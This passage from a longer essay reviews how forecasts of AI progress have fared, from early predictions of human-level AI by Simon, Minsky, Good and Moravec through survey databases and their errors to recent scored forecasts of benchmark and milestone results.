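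Extra labour should help most where checking a result takes little computing power, as with many mathematical proofs. Patel and Han quote the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says automated researchers could test much of the work on training data this way. Ideas that only work at large scale are harder, because each test uses a large share of a company's chips and adding researchers does not add chips. The transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny experiments, so many automated researchers working together could probably have identified it on modest hardware. If Ho is right about reasoning training, the same researchers would have tried it on models the size of GPT-2 and abandoned it.

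## How past dates for human-level AI have fared

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950, and many of those dates have passed. The best-known predictions come from a few confident pioneers. Some of the quotations are doubtful or quoted without context, so the original wording matters.

### The famous early dates

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could convince a judge, in a typed conversation, that it was a person. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) describes his forecast as a 30% pass rate by 2000. Turing had in mind only five minutes of questions, so a machine could pass without being able to do most of what people can. No program had clearly passed by 2000, though language models have since done so in experiments.

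The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the most quoted forecast, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the forecast to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser (2016) dates it to 1960, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected in the same passage that people would keep some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But Simon's reason was comparative advantage, the principle that people will do the work in which machines have the smallest lead over them, so people could keep those jobs even if machines could do them too. The passage therefore qualifies his forecast about employment more than his forecast about technology, which failed.

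Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016 before that happened, though "may" makes the statement hard to score. In 1967 he predicted more firmly that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 30 years, that date passed in 1997.

In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in Life magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. This is the boldest forecast linked to Minsky, but it may not be his. He denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser lists other reasons to distrust the article. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also got Turing's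 first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and wrote that a robot named Shakey could explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and codebreaker, revised his dates in public. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 for a machine that could design better machines, and in 1970 he named 1994, give or take ten years, for one far cleverer than any person. His 1962 reasoning resembled a forecast from a missing insight, because he thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a baby would then cost many times more, and matching a baby Newton only slightly more than that. He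 put the cost at about $500 million, within a factor of ten.

The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast human-level AI by extrapolating computing power. In 1988 he predicted it would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

### Ninety-five dates in one database

Armstrong and Sotala looked beyond the famous names. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone predicted only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

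This made the predictions comparable but discarded a lot of information. Under the midpoint rule, McCarthy's "five to 500 years" from 1977 becomes the year 2229, although he thought success by 1982 was possible. Phrases such as "within thirty years" also required judgement, because they could mean a range or an end date.

Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI were often fifty years apart, so at least one expert in each such pair must be wrong by 25 years or more. The predictions also clustered by time frame, with 34 of the 95 placing human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

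A popular explanation for the cluster is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too distant to embarrass them during their career. A more innocent explanation, which Muehlhauser (2016) suggests in a companion report on AI timelines, is that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may choose something between 10 and 50 years, because less than 10 seems too soon without a clear path and more than 50 seems overconfident. He judged by eye that the median forecast had moved back by about a year per calendar year. A constant hazard rate would produce the same pattern, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters were ignoring evidence.

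Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of that point, about 17% would fall that close by chance. The data therefore give the idea almost no support.

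Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and they showed much the same pattern of waiting times as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that this inference is flawed because short forecasts fail first.

For example, suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2015, three of the 10-year forecasts have failed, along with two of the 20-year forecasts and one of the 30-year forecasts. The 10-year forecasts are half of the failures but only a third of all the forecasts. If people's forecasting habits never change, failed forecasts should therefore tend to have shorter horizons than the full set. A close match between the two sets of horizons suggests that habits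 did change, or that 15 cases are too few to tell.

AI Impacts compared old and new predictions using a cleaned version of the database. Predictions from before and after 2000 were similar, with differences small enough to be chance. But all six from before 1980 gave a wait for human-level AI shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen less than 2% of the time if they came from the same distribution as the rest. So the earliest public forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones.

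### A mislabelled column

The study's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed that this finding came from a spreadsheet error. The public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how someone reached a prediction, which had "expert authority" as one possible entry. 62 predictions had that entry and 33 did not, exactly matching the study's counts of experts and non-experts.

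"Expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own judgement and non-experts who relied on what experts told them. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, was classed as a non-expert, and Darrach, the Life journalist, as an expert. Good, Moravec and three others were in both groups, so it isn't surprising that the groups made similar predictions.

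Armstrong supplied new figures that sort the predictors by occupation. AGI researchers here are people who work specifically on human-level AI rather than AI in general.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups' predictions appear to differ. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, and their answers resembled those of futurists. This could be because they knew more about the problem, or because people who expect quick success are more likely to go into AGI research. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that selecting a group for optimism moves the median forecast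 about two decades earlier.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala accepted the correction and said he was embarrassed by the mistake but proud that sharing the data had let someone find it. He argued that three things still supported the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychologists have found that people rarely develop expertise without feedback. The disagreement is good evidence that many individual dates are wrong, though their average could still be informative. The failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because only predictions whose dates have already passed could have failed so far.

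In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues repeated the first paper's finding about experts and non-experts. The same error makes the repeated finding unreliable too.

### The quieter scientists of 1972

Public predictions can misrepresent what a field believes. The best evidence is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that he said little about the method and that it's unclear whether he ran the poll himself. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of respondents expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50.

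These respondents were far more cautious than Minsky or Good. Their median answer was fifty years, or 2022, while the famous optimists had named dates in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, found that this median was longer than in almost every survey since. The survey offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so some people who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up. Both the 20-year and the 50-year dates have now passed, and the 42% who expected a longer wait appear to have been right.

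The original database counted the survey as a single prediction, so its 63 respondents (by Grace's count) together had the same weight as one journalist. The database contained only 11 other predictions from before 1980. Later entries were not very diverse either. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

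AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains why early dates are more likely to get into collections of predictions. People who expect AI within a decade have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in a century, and publishers have more reason to print their predictions. How researchers record predictions can add to the bias. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. An early version of the database recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's, because "not by 2029" gives no arrival date.

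Early sceptics were left out of the record in the same way. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Two years later Claude Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Both were closer to the truth than Simon, but a database of predicted dates can't include them because neither named a year.

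AI Impacts estimates that the median date for human-level AI is less than a decade earlier in public statements than in surveys. The difference was probably larger around 1970, judging by Michie's survey, but it is hard to measure because there are only a handful of public predictions from that time.

### Why every scored miss is too early

A prediction that human-level AI will arrive by a certain date can be shown to be too early once the date has passed, but no prediction can be shown to be too late until human-level AI arrives. Until then, every known miss will be a prediction that was too early, however well people forecast.

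Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2035, and nine people have predicted it for 1995, 2005, 2015 and so on up to 2075. Their median prediction is right, with four predictions too early and four too late. But someone checking in 2026 would find four failed predictions, all too early, and no successes. The field would look overoptimistic, even though the predictions as a group were unbiased.

Counting more predictions doesn't solve this, because they all concern one event. If a hundred people each give human-level AI a 50% chance by 2020 and it doesn't arrive, all hundred forecasts miss together, which is no more surprising than a single coin landing tails. Measuring calibration normally requires many separate events, so nobody can yet say whether forecasters who gave even odds of human-level AI were well calibrated.

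Simon's forecast contained no hedge, so no later event can make it correct. Forecasters who are nearly certain that human-level AI will arrive within a few years can also lose credibility quickly. But if someone gives it a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and it doesn't, that doesn't show they were wrong. A fair record would therefore need to include each forecaster's confidence, which Armstrong's single years leave out.

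### Waiting for an idea or for a computer

No one seems to have compared the accuracy of forecasts in which human-level AI depends on a new insight with those in which it depends on hardware. A comparison could start with the database, which records forecasting methods. Its categories, such as "outside view" and "causal model", don't separate the two groups, so someone would have to reread the original sources and reclassify the forecasts.

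Such a comparison would also have few cases. The search behind the database found only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power. People who think an idea is missing often give a very wide range or no date at all, so a simple count of misses would favour them. McCarthy's 500 years won't run out until 2477, whereas Moravec has already missed his date of 2010.

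McCarthy and Moravec disagreed about what was missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls working on computer vision in the early 1970s and finding the laboratory's mainframe hopelessly slow. McCarthy, his adviser, held that existing computers were powerful enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In Moravec's version of the joke, these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

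Moravec (1998) tried to measure the shortage of computing power in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. He compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that matching it takes 1 billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he estimated that matching all of it takes 100 trillion. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to reach this level in the 2020s. In a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), he called it "a giant mistake" to think that copying the conscious surface of thought would be enough, because most human intelligence is unconscious and needs far more computation and knowledge.

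His hardware forecast has held up better than his date for AI. By 2015, AI Impacts calculated that his method implied brain-equivalent computing was available for about $3 an hour, as Muehlhauser reports. Human-level AI did not follow at once, so this much hardware was not sufficient by itself. But the best AI systems since then have used vastly more computation than McCarthy's laboratory had. This makes McCarthy's claim that the computers of the 1970s were enough look doubtful, though it could still be true if someone finds a far more efficient algorithm.

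Evidence from other technologies gives hardware forecasters some support. Muehlhauser cites a large 2012 review, which found that forecasts based on measured trends were usually more accurate than expert judgement. He still gives little weight to brain comparisons, partly because forecasters' allowances for the difficulty of the software seemed to him to come from gut feeling.

### What would count as a miss in 2026

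Scoring old dates also requires agreement on whether human-level AI exists yet, and people in the field disagree about that. Altman has suggested that the world has more or less passed AGI, but Hassabis rejects this. When the ARC Prize Foundation published GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3, it said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that the model was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

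If human-level AI must be able to do almost any cognitive task, the case that it has arrived is weak, because OpenAI's agents still often need human help with research tasks that take a few hours.

If historians eventually settle on 2026 as the year human-level AI arrived, though, Moravec's first date would be 16 years too early and his second 14 years too late. The median answer in Michie's survey would be only four years too early, closer than most of the famous forecasters came. Predictions of too late a date could also be scored for the first time, and nearly everyone in the database who expected AI to take more than 75 years would have been wrong.

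A single arrival date wouldn't work for checking every prediction, because people had different events in mind. AI Impacts gives two examples from Kruel's interviews. Nils Nilsson, an early AI scientist, meant AI that could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, meant a system that processes information by roughly the same principles as a person, whether or not it has the same abilities. A system that could do the jobs Nilsson had in mind might never work by those principles.

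## How forecasts of narrower AI milestones have fared

Forecasts of human-level AI all concern one event that hasn't clearly happened, so nobody can yet measure how accurate they are. Forecasts of milestones are easier to judge because a milestone is a narrower achievement that people can check, such as beating the world chess champion or reaching a certain score on a mathematics test. The predicted dates for many milestones have now passed.

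### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives a program a 70% chance of winning a Go tournament, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the program wins and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it loses. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across their forecasts. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

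Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, and likewise for the other probabilities they use. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If three in ten milestones on a list come true, a forecaster who says 30% for each one is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, even with no idea which ones will come true.

### Chess, and a list of 32 tasks

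Some of Herbert Simon's forecasts were much easier to check than his claim about machines doing any human work. In an email, Simon (1998) traced them to a 1957 meeting on operations research, and he and Allen Newell published them in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. He was extrapolating from early successes, such as a program that already played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several others that could play rudimentary chess.

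In 1968 the best chess programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks AI predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That was 40 years after Simon's forecast, four times as long as the ten years he expected.

The first large set of milestone forecasts from AI researchers came much later. For AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three colleagues asked machine learning researchers about 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. For each task, at least 24 of them estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try.

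Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. The only milestone given a chance above 90%, winning the World Series of Poker, had happened, as had three of the seven given a 50% to 89% chance and six of the 24 given lower chances. The Brier score was 0.21.

The researchers would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to come 1.5 times sooner, so as a group they were neither much too early nor much too late. Levermore also shuffled their dates among the milestones once, which gave 0.31, so they seem to have known something about which tasks would come first. They didn't know a great deal, because someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each a 31% chance,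 would also have scored 0.21. However, his method put the researchers at a disadvantage, because it treated a milestone with a 10% chance by year five and a 50% chance by year ten as if the chance had stayed at 10% in between.

With so few cases, one or two verdicts can change the result. A reader of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* thought AI could already explain its own play in a game, citing a Meta system that negotiates in the board game Diplomacy. Levermore later revised his verdicts on this milestone and on winning at the video game StarCraft, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

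The researchers gave even odds that by about 2025 a program would beat the best Go players after practising on no more games than those players had played. Levermore judged that no program had managed this by 2023. This entry has caused more confusion because DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, and some people concluded that the experts had failed to predict something that had already happened. AlphaGo did not meet the condition, since it had played millions of games against itself.

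### Mathematics benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. The hardest benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by June 2025.

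On June 30, 2022, Google released results for its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%. The forecasters had expected reaching that level to take nearly four years, but it took less than one. Minerva appeared on the day of the deadline, so their forecast would have looked much better if the deadline had been slightly earlier. They also predicted a best score of 57.1% on MMLU, a collection of school and professional exams, but the actual best was 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% intervals. Their forecasts for the other two benchmarks were close, though they slightly overestimated progress on one, which tests whether image-recognition systems resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

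Forecasters did better in the next round. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several groups' forecasts for June 2023 and later. He ranked himself and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus joint first, followed by the AI experts in a 2022 tournament, the superforecasters in that tournament, and Hypermind. In their first forecasts for MATH, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%. They seem to have missed Minerva, a model that had already reached 50%.

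Steinhardt had expected experts to do worse, based on what colleagues had told him in hallway conversations. He now thinks experts deserve more trust when they write down probabilities and have some incentive to get them right.

### The 2022 tournament and the panels since

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and domain experts for a tournament of 172 questions about threats to humanity. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) assesses the 38 questions that had been settled by then. AI systems did better on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY than either the superforecasters or the domain experts thought likely.

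The largest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. On that question alone, their Brier scores would be 0.84 and 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records similar doubts from two AI safety researchers known for disagreeing about how suddenly AI will advance. Paul Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

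The tournament's participants weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected machines to remove between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

A newer panel made a similar mistake about programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025, in which the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of those problems. But the set had only 15 problems, so the model solved five where the 2026 forecast implied about two. A reader pointed out that earlier models had solved only one problem each but three different ones between them, which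 makes the jump look smaller.

People who already expected fast progress made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts that 421 people gave the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, around the start of 2025. Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
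|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
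| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey respondents' forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their revenue forecast was off by almost half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Many respondents assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion.

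### Forecasts that ran too fast

Self-driving cars are the usual example of a milestone that came late. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would experience them within five years. Google's project, now called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, eight years after his forecast, and most people still couldn't take one. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none.

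A car that drives itself well in a demonstration may be far from safe enough to sell. Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving, told Patel in 2025 that each nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. By that estimate, a demonstration that works nine times out of ten is only the first of several equally long stages.

Some forecasts for 2025 also greatly overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year and rates it mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36.

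The most thoroughly graded example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to the lead author's median when they began writing. They also included specific details even when each was unlikely, so a single wrong detail is only weak evidence against the forecast.

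The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a development the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take about 18 months. The project later put the pace at about 75%.

Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its valuation was well behind. The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was low mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, so the scenario's starting point was too high. In a later exchange on Second Thoughts, one of them stressed the difference between getting the level wrong and getting the rate wrong.

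The grade for the length of programming task that AI can complete depends heavily on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path through the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as their published curve, which contained an error. The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting all 15 equally would have raised the first overall grade from 65% to 75%, but the forecasters rejected this because seven of them concerned computing power, which they considered less informative.

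At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The adjusted forecast is between mid-2028 and mid-2030, to account for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff.

### Whether there is a pattern

Simon and the car makers predicted milestones too early, while most panels since 2021 have predicted benchmark results too late. One possible reason is that Brin and Musk were promoting their own companies' work, whereas the panels combined many people's answers, including cautious ones. People also remember bold forecasts that failed, as they do with forecasts of human-level AI.

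The accuracy of a forecast probably also depends on the kind of task. Benchmarks have clear questions and checkable answers, and companies train their models to do well on them, while a self-driving car has to deal with whatever happens on the road. The 2016 survey included both kinds of task, and Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding but more slowly in games and robotics. The researchers' longest forecast was 50 years, for AI to prove publishable theorems that it had also thought of itself. Ten years later, AI systems have proved results that leading mathematicians consider publishable, though people disagree about how many of the questions the systems came up with.

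Practical use often lags behind benchmark scores, but revenue is a large exception. The AI Digest's forecasters expected faster progress than most people did and still badly underestimated how much customers would pay. Sales of unreliable products can grow quickly if customers find them useful enough for some tasks.

Forecasters can't simply correct for past errors, because those errors went in both directions. Progress in chess was four times slower than forecast, and progress on MATH was four times faster. If the expert in the opening example could also be off by a factor of four either way, "15 years" would mean anything from under four years to 60. Chess and MATH are extreme cases, but a forecaster who lengthened the MATH forecast to correct for the early optimists' mistake would have made it even worse.

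### What the milestones required

This record can help date a missing insight only if some of the milestones required one. Deep Blue won mainly by examining around 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips. It also skipped pointless replies, a trick that McCarthy's chess master had overlooked but programmers had known for decades. By 1997 IBM could afford computation on a scale that McCarthy had considered excessive. Simon's forecast was therefore 30 years too early for a goal that mostly needed faster machines.

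Minerva was a large language model with additional training on 26 billion tokens, or word fragments, of mathematical text, which was mostly an extension of known methods. By June 2023 the best permitted MATH score had risen by about another 18 percentage points, and Steinhardt attributed a large part of this to a bigger and better-trained model. He thought roughly eight points came from training the model to write solutions step by step in a fixed format. The researchers had done this only to make the answers easier to check, so they discovered its benefit by accident. He found that the gains on MMLU came mainly from scale.

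Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad is the best candidate for a milestone that required a new idea. It was achieved by reasoning models, which OpenAI first released in September 2024, two years after the forecasting tournament. If gold required that method, the superforecasters gave almost no chance to the discovery of an idea that somebody found within two years. But people who think AI needs only incremental work can also count this case as evidence for their view, as they do with reasoning models in general.

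The milestones that AI systems missed may be better evidence about an idea that is still missing. Three tasks in the 2016 survey limited how much practice a system could have: winning at Go after only as many games as a human plays, playing Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and recognising an object from a single example. The researchers surveyed gave these even odds of being met within 5 to 8.5 years, and Levermore judged all three unmet in 2023. This fits Sutskever's complaint that machines learn far less than people do from the same experience. However, AI systems had met a related milestone, grouping images of objects they hadn't seen before, and four tasks are too few to show much.

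So the record mostly consists of forecasts of grind, and these have often been wrong by a large factor. This weakens Armstrong and Sotala's view that grind is fairly predictable, at least for goals as new as these. It should be even harder to predict when an unknown insight will arrive, but perhaps only one settled case can test that.

### Whether skill carries over

Forecasters' success on narrower milestones is some reason to trust them on human-level AI. Levermore cites evidence that good forecasters tend to be good across topics, and thinks his result should slightly raise confidence in the same researchers' forecasts of human-level AI. Steinhardt credits calibration practice for making his ranges wide enough, whereas most beginners make their 95% intervals too narrow. That habit should help in forecasting any uncertain date, including the date of an insight.

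However, forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions hasn't shown who is right about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their views on long-term risks. Accurate forecasters disagreed about those risks as much as inaccurate ones did. Among the AI Digest's forecasters, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

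Neither the individual participants in the tournament nor their combined forecasts beat a formula that continued the current trend. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22 for his own AI forecasts. He did best where he could extrapolate numbers, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or a sense that a field was "hot". This is another problem for forecasting a missing algorithm, because no trend leads up to an insight that nobody has had, and a forecaster has to rely on the kind of judgement that worked least well for Brundage.

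AI systems may soon be as good at forecasting as people are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from the institute's own forecasting test. Good Judgment's reply, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, argues that the way the test is set up favours an early win for AI, largely regardless of who forecasts better. Even if the models have caught up, they, like the human forecasters, have shown their skill on questions that resolved quickly.

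Two people can also agree about every milestone and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it will take several decades. Much of their disagreement is about how strongly high benchmark scores are evidence that human-level AI is near. If Erdil is right that they are weak evidence, even a perfect record of forecasting benchmarks would not make someone's forecast of human-level AI reliable.
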